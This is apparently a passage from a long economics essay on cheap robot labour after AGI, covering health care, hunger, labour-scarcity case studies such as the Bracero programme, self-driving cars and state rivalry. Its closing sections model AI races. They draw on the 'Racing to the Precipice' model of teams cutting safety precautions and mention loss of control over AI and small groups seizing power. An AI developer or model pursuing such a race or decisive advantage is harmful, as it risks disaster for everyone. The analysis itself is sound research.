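Machines already help with medical supply in Rwanda, where drones carry blood from central depots to hospitals. A 2022 study in *The Lancet Global Health* by Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues found that the blood arrived on average 79 minutes sooner than the estimated driving time, and that hospitals threw away 67% less expired blood. Hospitals could keep smaller stocks because they could get more within the hour. They still needed staff to give the transfusions.

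Health workers are often scarce because governments have no money to hire them. Several African countries have trained nurses who cannot find jobs for this reason. Suppose a district needs 30 nurses at $5,000 a year each but has only $50,000, enough for ten. If robots provided the same care for a third of the price, that budget would pay for all the care the district needs. The strongest argument for machine labour in health care is that it would make existing budgets go further, though a district with no health budget would still need outside funding.

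### Finding new treatments

A shortage of physical labour limits medical research less than it limits care. Laboratory robots already move liquids between tubes and photograph cells, and better ones could run many more experiments at once. But more robots would not shorten the roughly three weeks a mouse takes to produce a litter, or the months a slow-growing tumour takes to respond to a drug.

Clinical trials have the same problem. Suppose a disease affects 2% of people a year and a vaccine halves the risk. In a trial of 10,000 people, half of them vaccinated, about 150 will fall ill in a year, which might be enough to show that the vaccine works. A trial of 40,000 people would reach 150 cases in three months, and machine labour could make a trial of that size affordable. But finding out whether protection lasts three years takes three years, however many people take part.

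Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He accepts that biological processes in cells and patients limit how fast research can go, but argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, which makes their benefit slow to detect. A drug that cured nearly everyone would need a much smaller trial. This is true, and it shows the value of better ideas for drugs, which would come from AI's cognitive work. Robots would contribute by testing more of those ideas.

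The wait for a new vaccine can have little to do with a lack of labour, as the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, shows. Its last large trial ran from 2009 to 2014. The World Health Organization then asked for pilot programmes, which began in 2019, and recommended the vaccine for wide use in 2021, seven years after the trial ended. The delay was mostly because officials wanted more evidence on safety and the pilots needed funding. In the pilot areas, deaths among children old enough to receive the vaccine fell by 13%.

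| Step | Main limit today | Likely effect of cheap machine labour |
|---|---|---|
| Building water pipes, sewers, clinics and roads | Money to pay for labour and materials | Large |
| Nursing, injections and home visits | Trained staff and money to pay them | Large, once robots can safely handle patients |
| Making existing drugs and vaccines | Money, and sometimes patents or factory capacity | Moderate |
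| Laboratory experiments | Skill, equipment and the speed of living things | More experiments, with little change to how long each takes |
| Clinical trials | Biology, recruitment and cost | Larger trials, but often the same wait |
| Approval | Regulation | Very small |

So if each year of delay means more deaths, most of the deaths that robots themselves could prevent are in the first two rows of the table. Changing how regulators and funders work would do more than robots to speed up new cures, and governments could do that before AGI exists.

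### Who would pay

If each of the 645 million hungry people could spend an extra dollar a day on food, together they would spend about $235 billion more a year. Americans spent $2.58 trillion on food in 2024. A company choosing where to send its first robots would therefore look to the American market. It would leave feeding the hungry to states and donors, because that work would benefit society more than it would profit the company.

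Governments' record on relieving hunger is mixed at best. Starchy staples cost about 31 cents per 500 calories at the prices used for the UN's healthy diet. Giving every hungry person 500 calories a day would cost around $72 billion a year, adjusted for local prices and excluding delivery. This is under 3% of what Americans spend on food. The world could already afford it but has not done it. Cheap machine labour might reduce the bill to $40 billion, but it is hard to be confident that governments unwilling to pay $72 billion would pay $40 billion.

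Donor spending on food in crisis countries has fallen back to its 2016 and 2017 level, according to FAO and WFP, although the share of people there who need urgent help has nearly doubled since 2016. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated for years that the best health programmes, such as handing out mosquito nets, can save a life for roughly $5,000. If the chance to save lives were a strong incentive for rich countries, they would have fully funded such programmes long ago.

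Growth could help poor countries even if rich countries became no more generous. Rich countries have usually given about 0.3% of their income in official aid. If their physical output grew tenfold and they gave away the same share of it, poor countries would receive ten times as many goods, which would be enough to transform many of them. Recent aid cuts are a reason to doubt that the share would hold, particularly if rich countries were spending heavily to compete with each other.

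Governments have a stronger motive when the hungry are their own voters. India gives free grain to around 800 million people, far more than any foreign donor feeds. Sen observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because elections and a free press push governments to prevent one. A government under that pressure would have good reason to buy machines that built canals or ran clinics. A government that got its revenue from automated mines might not, and Binder compares that future to today's oil states, whose rulers can often ignore their people.

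Donors can also create a market before a product exists through an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy the product at a set price if someone develops it or builds the capacity to make it. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers got $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply, and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 afterwards. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the scheme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children.

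A similar promise could pay robot makers for each household they connected to clean water. Donors would need to define the result clearly enough that companies couldn't collect for pipes that leaked a year later. The pneumococcal vaccines were close to completion in 2009, so the scheme mostly paid for factories. That makes it a weaker guide to whether a pledge would persuade a company to invent a robot nurse from scratch, when rich hospitals would be a far bigger market.

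### When robots take the wages that buy the food

The poor countries that grew fastest over the past half century mostly did so by selling goods made by low-paid workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that automation could reverse these gains. Labour-saving machines reduce the value of labour, which is poor countries' most abundant resource, and machines that use less raw material would hurt the countries that export it.

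Bangladesh earns over four-fifths of its export income from clothing. If robots in Ohio sewed shirts more cheaply, Bangladeshi factories would have to cut wages or close. The country would also lose much of the foreign currency it uses to buy wheat and cooking oil. A former garment worker might then eat less even if world food prices fell.

The development economist Dani Rodrik made a related argument in *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and Developing Economies* (2018). He noted that international buyers want exact and consistent quality, which usually requires a particular machine. A poor country then can't make up for its lack of technology by using more workers, so its low wages give it less of an advantage. He had earlier found that countries now start losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than Europe did. A country that has not yet industrialised might never get the period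 of mass factory employment that made others rich.

Robots have so far brought little of this work back to rich countries. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Sewing soft cloth is still hard for machines. The lowest-paid workers would also be the hardest to undercut, so they might keep their jobs longer than factory workers in Mexico or China, until robots got cheaper.

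Farmers face a different risk, because they sell food as well as eat it. *The Decline and Rise of Agricultural Productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa since 1961* (Block 2016), a chapter based on older data, put two-thirds of the region's people in rural areas, with nearly half of the rural population working in farming. Cheap imported grain would hardly affect a family that eats everything it grows, but a family that sells half its maize to pay for school and medicine would lose income, while its neighbours in town ate better. Cheaper roads and irrigation could leave that family better off, so a lot depends on whether they came before the imports.

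Some poor countries would gain from the build-out itself, because they mine the copper and other metals that robots and power lines need. The income would go first to the mines' owners, and if machines did the digging, few local people would earn wages. A miner's family might benefit only if the government taxed the mine and spent the money on them.

A rich country that automated could tax its robot owners to support the workers they replaced. But if an automated shirt factory in Ohio displaced garment workers in Bangladesh, the Bangladeshi government could not tax it. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore call for changes to international rules so that poorer countries share in the gains. No institution today has the power to tax factories in one country to support workers in another, and the governments that host the factories would have to agree to create one.

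## How strongly firms automate when labour is scarce or expensive

When American wages rose, clothing companies moved their sewing to countries such as Bangladesh, because machines could not do it. In other industries, firms that were short of workers brought in machines within a few years. In several shortages that economists have studied, how firms responded depended heavily on whether a suitable machine already existed.

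### Adopting machines and inventing them

Expensive labour can speed up automation because firms may adopt existing machines sooner and inventors may work harder on machines that replace the expensive workers.

Firms adopt a machine when it costs less than the workers it would replace. Suppose a worker takes ten hours to pick a tonne of fruit, and a machine can do it for $250. At $20 an hour the worker costs $200, so the grower keeps hiring. At $30 an hour the worker costs $300, and the grower buys the machine. If many growers have similar costs, a modest rise in wages can make most of them switch at about the same time. A grower whose crop no machine can pick has to pay higher wages, grow less or plant something else.

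San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, explains that scarce labour can encourage or discourage invention, depending on what the new technology does. If pickers become scarce, a machine that replaces them will sell better, but a tool that helps each picker work faster may sell worse because fewer pickers are left to use it.

### Ageing workforces and robots

Older people are less likely to do physically demanding factory jobs, so countries with ageing workforces run short of workers for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, used data on 60 countries from 1993 to 2014 to examine whether such countries install more robots. They measured ageing by the ratio of people over 56 to people aged 21 to 55.

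Where this ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points, industry added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the period. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in adoption between the two would have been about half as large.

Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results when they repeated the analysis with ageing predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1984. They did this in case ageing only appeared to cause automation, for example because robots changed how many young immigrants a country attracted. Ageing countries also imported more automatic welding machines, but not more computers or vending machines. This suggests their firms were replacing factory workers and not just buying more technology of every kind.

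Sixty countries is a small sample, and some of the fastest-ageing, such as Germany and South Korea, have large car industries. Controlling for the size of each country's manufacturing sector and its earlier use of robots reduces the estimated effect of ageing by about a fifth.

An increase in ageing as large as the gap between Germany and the United States was also associated with 24% more robotics patents, relative to other patents. But firms adopted robots most in industries where machines could already do more of the work.

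Over two decades of growing labour scarcity, firms added fairly few robots, which made up for only a small part of the missing labour. In 1990, the average country had 27 people over 56 for every 100 aged 21 to 55. Raising that to 37 cuts the younger group from 787 to 730 in every thousand people in the two groups. If each of the 1.6 extra robots did the work of three people, they would replace about five of the missing 57. Some of those 57 would never have worked in a factory, and other machines also helped.

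### California's tomatoes and the end of the Bracero programme

Ageing shrinks a workforce gradually, but American farms lost a large part of theirs almost at once when the US government ended the Bracero programme on 31 December 1964. Under the Bracero agreements, which began in 1942, Mexican men had come to the United States for seasonal farm work, eventually almost half a million a year. The government hoped that ending the programme would raise American farm workers' pay.

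*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. Its model predicts that losing 30% of a state's seasonal workers would raise farm wages by about 12% if growers changed nothing else, and by about 3% if they could only buy more of the kind of equipment they already had. The data rule out both predictions. Wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers, and Americans did not take more of the seasonal jobs.

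Machines explain part of this result. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers had bought one. California's growers started buying them as soon as the braceros left. Machines picked less than 5% of the state's tomatoes for canning in 1964 and about 95% in 1968. Machine use did not jump like this in Ohio, which the change did not affect. The harvester helped keep wages down, since growers would sooner buy one than pay pickers much more.

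The machine was available because two researchers at the University of California, Coby Lorenzen and Jack Hanna, had started work on it in the 1940s. Lorenzen designed the harvester, and Hanna bred a tougher tomato that ripened all at once. If they had started in 1965, growers would probably have waited more than a decade for it.

Growers of other crops had no such machine and harvested most asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, citrus fruit and melons by hand. Clemens and colleagues examined six important crops without an advanced harvesting machine and found that production of five fell sharply and stayed low. Production of tomatoes and cotton, which machines could harvest, dipped only briefly.

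Inventors responded to the shortage. San searched the text of patents for the names of 16 crops and found that patents for harvesting machines rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on foreign workers, and stayed high for more than 15 years. The increase was larger for tasks that needed a lot of labour, as we would expect if inventors were trying to replace workers.

But patents do not always lead to working machines. Foreign workers had supplied 55% of seasonal labour for lettuce, the highest share of any crop San studied. Six decades later, workers still cut most head lettuce and pick almost all strawberries by hand. A strawberry picker has to find ripe fruit under the leaves and remove it without bruising it, and engineers are only now building machines that can do this at a useful speed.

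### Mississippi's cotton after the flood

Cotton growers in the Mississippi valley faced a labour shortage when machines could do only part of the work. In 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters used refugee camps to hold on to their Black workers, sometimes by force, but many Black families left for good.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded and unflooded counties within the same states, 163 in all. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones. White newcomers kept the total population roughly constant, but they probably cost planters more to employ because they had better opportunities elsewhere.

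Mechanisation took longer. In 1930, farm equipment in flooded counties was not clearly worth more than in similar unflooded counties. By 1940 it was worth 81% more, or 46% more after allowing for differences in geography such as soil and distance from the river. Tractors were still rare, and the flood had added only about one for every 25 farms. Planters had also bought more mules and horses.

Tractors for ploughing and planting existed well before the flood, but nobody sold a practical cotton-picking machine until the 1940s. Because cotton still had to be picked by hand, tractors were less profitable, and planters had a reason to put off buying them. Suppose a plantation needs 60 workers in spring and 100 at harvest, and tractors would cut the spring number to 42. If the planter has to keep all 100 on annual contracts to be sure of having them for the harvest, the tractors save no wages.

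The gap in equipment value between flooded counties and others widened in the following decades, when mechanical pickers were spreading. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was probably too small to spur the invention of such machines. Their study is mainly evidence that planters who had lost cheap labour bought machines that others had already developed.

Scarcity made machines the landowners' best remaining choice, but they would have preferred to keep their workers and used their political influence to try. Land values in the flooded counties did not rise sharply, and profits at one of the largest plantation companies did not rise. San similarly found that farm values fell in counties that had relied on braceros.

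### Self-driving vehicles

The reward for automating driving is much larger than the reward for automating tomato growing. About two million Americans drive heavy lorries, at a typical wage of around $57,000, which adds up to more than $110 billion a year. Taxi, bus and delivery drivers' wages would add to that. Companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving vehicles by 2022, according to a McKinsey estimate reported by Bloomberg. Many of the people in charge of these efforts expected quick results.

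| Forecast | Year made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will have access within five years | 2012 | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford: a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021 | 2016 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | 2016 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
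| Elon Musk of Tesla: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after it had spent more than $10 billion and one of the cars had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

Waymo kept going, and by 2026 its robotaxis operated in more than ten US cities and had driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion and reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Yet 17 years after Google started the project, the service was still tiny compared with Uber, which was arranging about 270 million trips a week worldwide.

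Rare events caused much of the delay. A self-driving car can handle ordinary traffic and still fail when a police officer waves it through a red light. Suppose that once every 100,000 kilometres the software meets a situation it can't handle, and each taxi drives that far in a year. A company testing ten taxis would see ten failures a year, but one running 10,000 taxis would see 27 a day. More money could pay for more testing, but nobody knew in advance how much would be enough. Waymo also has to map each new city and adapt its software, so even a working system spreads slowly.

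Delay also makes the reward worth less. To an investor who wants 10% a year, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth $39 today. This helps explain why companies with good reasons to automate driving gave up on it. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, had the money to wait, and the size of the potential profit probably helped persuade it to continue.

Many robots have an easier task than self-driving cars. A warehouse robot that gets confused can stop and call for help, and dropping a box rarely hurts anyone. Robots that handle patients or live electrical wiring would need to be about as reliable as a self-driving car, and would also have to manage physical contact.

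### Why installing a robot costs more than buying one

Even when a robot can do a job, the total cost of putting it to work in a particular factory is often several times the price of the robot arm. Specialist companies called integrators design the workstation, fit the gripper, program the movements and maintain the robot. The factory also needs feeders that present each part in the right position, and fences or sensors to protect people. Production may have to stop during installation.

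In an invented example, a robot arm costs $50,000, its gripper, feeders and fences cost $60,000, and engineering, programming and testing cost $90,000. The robot saves $80,000 a year after running costs.

| What changes | Installed cost | Yearly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $80,000 | 2.5 years |
| The saving rises by a quarter because wages are higher | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 years |
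| The arm is free | $150,000 | $80,000 | 1.9 years |
| AI does nine-tenths of the engineering | $119,000 | $80,000 | 1.5 years |
| The product changes every year, at $60,000 a time | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10 years |

The last row shows why robots weld millions of identical car bodies but rarely assemble furniture in small batches. Higher wages strengthen the case for automating small batches a little, but a small manufacturer would benefit more from a robot that it could set up in an afternoon. Robot arms have become cheaper, but this has not solved the setup problem.

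Large companies can use the same engineering at many sites. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots, many of which carry shelves or goods to workers, who pick out the items. Its engineers arranged warehouses around what simple machines could do and left much of the difficult handling to people.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the locations of robot integrators to see where American firms were installing robots, since integrators tend to locate near their customers. Areas that were ageing faster were more likely to have an integrator. A region without integrators may automate slowly even if its wages are high, because few people there know how to install a robot. AI that could do the integrators' work would remove this obstacle.

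### Investment in robots and the return to buyers

Investors have put billions of dollars into robots that should need less of this engineering. Figure, an American humanoid maker, announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. Skild AI, which develops software to control robots, raised about $1.4 billion in January 2026. The Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics division of ABB, one of the largest makers of industrial robots, for $5.4 billion.

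Investors valued Figure, which had sold very few robots, at about seven times the price of a division with $2.3 billion in yearly sales, because they were betting on a machine that could do many jobs. Such bets fund research but are poor evidence of when the machine will work. Tesla planned to build about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and fell far short, but continued to talk about making a million a year.

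The Chinese government is also paying for robots. In March 2025 it announced a fund intended to draw about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) into robotics, AI and other advanced technologies over 20 years. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the state had allocated more than $20 billion to the humanoid industry over the previous year. State purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024.

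By November 2025, China had more than 150 companies making humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, warned that very similar products could flood the market and crowd out research. Officials had already seen subsidised makers of solar panels and electric cars build too many factories.

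Subsidies can increase sales of robots that cost more than they save. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and saves its owner $8,000 a year, or $24,000 in all. No firm would buy it at full price. With a 30% subsidy the owner pays $21,000 and gains $3,000, but the country has spent $30,000 to save $24,000. The $6,000 loss could still be worthwhile if makers learned how to build a better robot. But few humanoids work in factories yet, and makers will learn less about factory work from robots that greet shoppers.

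Firms that buy ordinary industrial robots seem to do well. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found in *Robots and Firms* (2021) that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25% within four years, compared with similar firms that did not. Adopters also ended up employing more people. But firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt robots, and the gain in output does not show how long each robot took to pay for itself.

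Evidence on humanoids is much weaker. Michael Tam, an executive at the Chinese maker UBTech, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people at tasks such as stacking boxes. At 40%, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as one person on an eight-hour shift. If that person costs a Chinese factory $14,000 a year and the robot costs $60,000 to buy and install, the robot would take more than four years to pay for itself, not counting repairs. Where the worker costs $60,000 a year, it would take one year. If humanoids become reliable, this difference in wages should strongly affect where firms adopt them.

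### When wages set the pace

Wages and profits determine how quickly firms automate once they can buy a machine that does the whole job. California's tomato growers took about four years to switch after such a machine became available. Before one exists, high wages mainly affect how much people spend on trying to invent it, and that spending did not let lettuce growers or car companies guarantee when it would work.

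Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect AGI to supply much of the missing knowledge. An AI that could learn a new job in a few hours would make existing robot arms useful for making small batches of furniture, and could help design better ones. The tomato harvester would be a good guide to how quickly firms would automate the jobs these arms can do, although manufacturers would first have to make enough robots. The long wait for self-driving cars seems a better guide for jobs that need robot hands nobody yet knows how to build, unless AGI also made the research much faster.

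Automation can also weaken the incentive for more automation. San points out that when AI replaces workers, more people look for other jobs, which lowers wages and makes the next machine less profitable. The braceros left before the mechanical harvesters arrived, but drivers and clerks replaced by AI would still need work. Suppose many of them retrained as electricians and the cost of an electrician fell from $40 an hour to $20. A robot that could do an hour's worth of the same wiring for $30 would no longer be worth buying. This would not happen if construction grew fast enough to keep electricians scarce.

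## Whether rivalry forces states to race

A government that feared a rival might keep buying robots after falling wages had made them unprofitable for firms. The more robots its rival had, the more it would want, so the two governments could end up automating faster than either would like. Shulman considers military competition the strongest pressure against slowing down. Its strength would depend on how valuable a lead is and on whether rivals can trust each other not to seek one.

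### What a head start is worth

Industrial capacity matters most in long wars, because each side has to keep replacing what it loses. In 1944, American factories built about 96,000 aircraft, while German and Japanese factories together built about 68,000. A country at war normally has to divide its people between the army and the factories. Full automation would remove that trade-off, because machines would do the factory work and could operate many of the weapons too.

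The side with more factories can still lose a war. The United States withdrew from Vietnam and Afghanistan after fighting far poorer opponents. North Korea's economy is less than a fiftieth the size of South Korea's, but its few dozen nuclear weapons make much stronger countries reluctant to attack it.

Suppose two countries of equal size both have the technology for full automation, and one starts two years before the other. If automated production doubles every year, the first country has four times the output of the second by the time the second starts. From then on both double every year, so the ratio stays at four. In general, the ratio is 2^(head start / doubling time).

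| Doubling time | Output ratio with a six-month lead | Output ratio with a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 256 |

The top row is close to the start of Binder's build-out, so a government that waited two years to see whether the robots worked would lose little at first. But if it stayed two years behind, the ratio would rise from 1.4 to 4 once production was doubling every year.

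A fourfold advantage in output would be enormous in a long war without nuclear weapons. It might still not let a country dominate all its rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). If a rival had 500 nuclear warheads and missile defences stopped 99% of them, five would still get through. Four times as many factories could build more interceptors, but few governments would risk losing several cities if the interceptors failed. A country with 256 times the output might have weapons that nobody can now imagine, so its rivals could rely less on nuclear deterrence.

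### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and calls his conclusions tentative. Countries keep the same relative size if they all grow at the same steady rate, but he expects growth to accelerate after AGI as countries build their own robot workers.

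In his simplest version, countries neither trade nor copy each other, and a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Output after t years is then Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose country A starts with an output of 100 and country B with 50, and k is 0.001. A first grows at 10% a year and B at 5%. After five years A produces 200 and B about 67, so A's output has risen from twice B's to three times B's. After nine years A produces 1,000 and B about 91.

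The formula gives A infinite output after ten years, so it must fail before then. Growth would have to accelerate for long enough to create a large gap before land, energy or the limits of technology slowed it. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow somewhat like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader would need to start with over half of world output to avoid this. He thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share rose eightfold. A quarter share cannot rise eightfold, but the 70% figure makes sense if American output grew eightfold relative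 to other countries' combined output, from one-third of theirs to eight-thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

But no country makes everything it needs. American engineers, for example, would take years to reproduce the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade cutting every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would need 19 months to recover, and he thinks a government might accept that loss to gain lasting dominance. It could also loosen its trade ties gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

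He is more convinced by the objection that other states can copy the leader. The leader has to invent each new technology, while others can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI might direct German workers to build advanced robots in a German factory. The next generation of robots would then start out in Germany too, where the government could tax them.

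Copying might be too slow to help if the leader were improving very quickly. If German engineers need 18 months to understand a new robot and start making it, Germany is in effect 18 months behind. An otherwise equal leader would then have 2.8 times Germany's output if output doubled every year, and 64 times if it doubled every three months. Followers with good AI could copy faster, so it matters a lot whether the leader sells them its best systems.

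Davidson therefore thinks that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to ban sales that its own companies wanted to make. These bans would reduce the leader's income for a time and offend voters who value free trade and friendly relations with other democracies. He thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try it.

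Members of a bloc would have to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. If 51 equal partners outgrew 49 others, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader could also make its lead permanent by using it to claim most of the resources in space.

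He sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack, which is probably the biggest gap in the argument. If B's generals expected A's advantage to grow from two to eleven, they would have reason to fight early. Before the First World War, some German generals favoured fighting soon because they thought that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to defeat. A country that tried to outgrow its rivals peacefully would still frighten them, and nuclear powers could do it great harm before it pulled far enough ahead.

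### When racing is the best choice

Game theory can show how much of a race comes from ambition and how much from fear. Suppose two states each choose to race towards full automation or to restrain themselves, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and show how much each state values each outcome.

| Outcome | Racing alone brings a large prize | Racing alone is dangerous | Rivals catch cheating early |
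|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | Racer 8, other 0 | Racer 5, other 0 | Racer 3, other 1 |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| When restraint pays | Never | If the rival is more than 67% likely to restrain itself | If the rival is more than 25% likely to restrain itself |

When the prize is large, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back still does better by racing.

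In the second case, accidents or the risk of attack reduce the value of racing alone to 5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back wants to do the same. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 6p on average and racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better if p is over two-thirds. In the last column, inspectors discover cheating soon enough for the other state to respond, so restraint becomes the better choice at a much lower p.

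States also make such choices repeatedly. Even with the large prize, a state might hold back this year because racing would bring it 8 now but only 2 a year after its rival retaliated. On these numbers, restraint is better if the state values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. The threat of retaliation no longer deters racing if one year's lead is enough to dominate the rival, because a dominated rival cannot retaliate. A state that believes it can gain such a decisive strategic advantage may therefore stop cooperating, even if it is wrong.

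The most questionable number in the table is the 2 that each side gets if both race. Missiles are nearly useless to the public, but robot factories can also build houses and water pipes, so the payoff could be higher. If it were 7 for each side, there would be no reason to prevent the race. The argument for mutual restraint holds only if speed itself brings serious dangers, such as war or the loss of control over AI.

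A race can also start between states that would both prefer restraint. Suppose A builds robot factories because its workforce is ageing, and also makes some drones to guard its coast. A plant that makes tractors could switch to armoured vehicles, so B cannot tell what the factories are for and builds more of its own. If A previously thought B was 80% likely to hold back and now thinks 60%, racing becomes A's better choice in the second column, even though neither state has become more aggressive. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950.

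Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can distinguish weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Robot factories make that distinction harder to draw than tanks do, because the factories have so many civilian uses. It is much less clear whether they would favour attackers, as cheap drones have so far helped both attackers and defenders.

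### Why a close race could be more dangerous

States in a hurry may also take more risks with the technology. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this for teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

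Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d and takes precautions s. The other team can overtake only by reducing its own precautions to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will therefore not try to overtake if (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which holds when s is no more than d/e. The leader can thus take precautions of d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

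If the lead is 0.2 and the teams would hate a rival's victory as much as a disaster, enmity (e) is 1 and the leader chooses precautions of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces that chance to 60%. If e falls to 0.2 with the lead still at 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

Disaster also becomes more likely with more teams, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less obviously, *Racing to the precipice* finds that teams take greater risks when they know more about everyone's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose precautions of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is about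 67%. Teams that learn they are nearly level take almost no precautions.

Despite this result, states may still have reason to inspect each other, because they can use what they learn to enforce an agreement, whereas the teams in the model can use it only to race harder. In the model, the winner also gets everything. That is more plausible for the first superintelligent AI than for robot factories, since the second country to build the factories would still have them.

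### Lead, slow down or threaten sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead in AI. He expects AI far beyond human ability to bring a decisive military advantage, like the technological lead that helped an American-led coalition defeat Iraq in 1991 with few losses. He also thinks a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system, while a country two months ahead could not. Once the American lead was clear, he would have the United States offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

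The race model partly supports this, because a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But only one country can be two years ahead. If the United States and China both follow Aschenbrenner's advice, they may spend more on racing and end up as close together as before, and more hostile to each other. His offer would also come when China had every reason to doubt that the United States would keep its promises.

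Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race can encourage governments to treat it as one. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

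False alarms of this kind are a good reason to ask for evidence of what a rival is doing. China's support for robots, for example, is partly meant to promote economic growth, so the number of robots it installs is poor evidence of military intentions. But the critics' argument has limits, because a large lead in automated production would be valuable whether or not anyone called the competition a race, and governments would probably notice this without being told.

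Some people who favour racing also fear that authoritarian states could industrialise faster, because they can override local objections and hold down consumption. In the earlier example of a country with only a steelworks and a machine works, the yearly growth rate equals the share of output reinvested. If one government forced its people to accept 80% reinvestment and another country chose 50%, after five years the first would have 19 times its starting number of machines and the second 7.6 times. China already invests around 40% of its output, about twice the American share.

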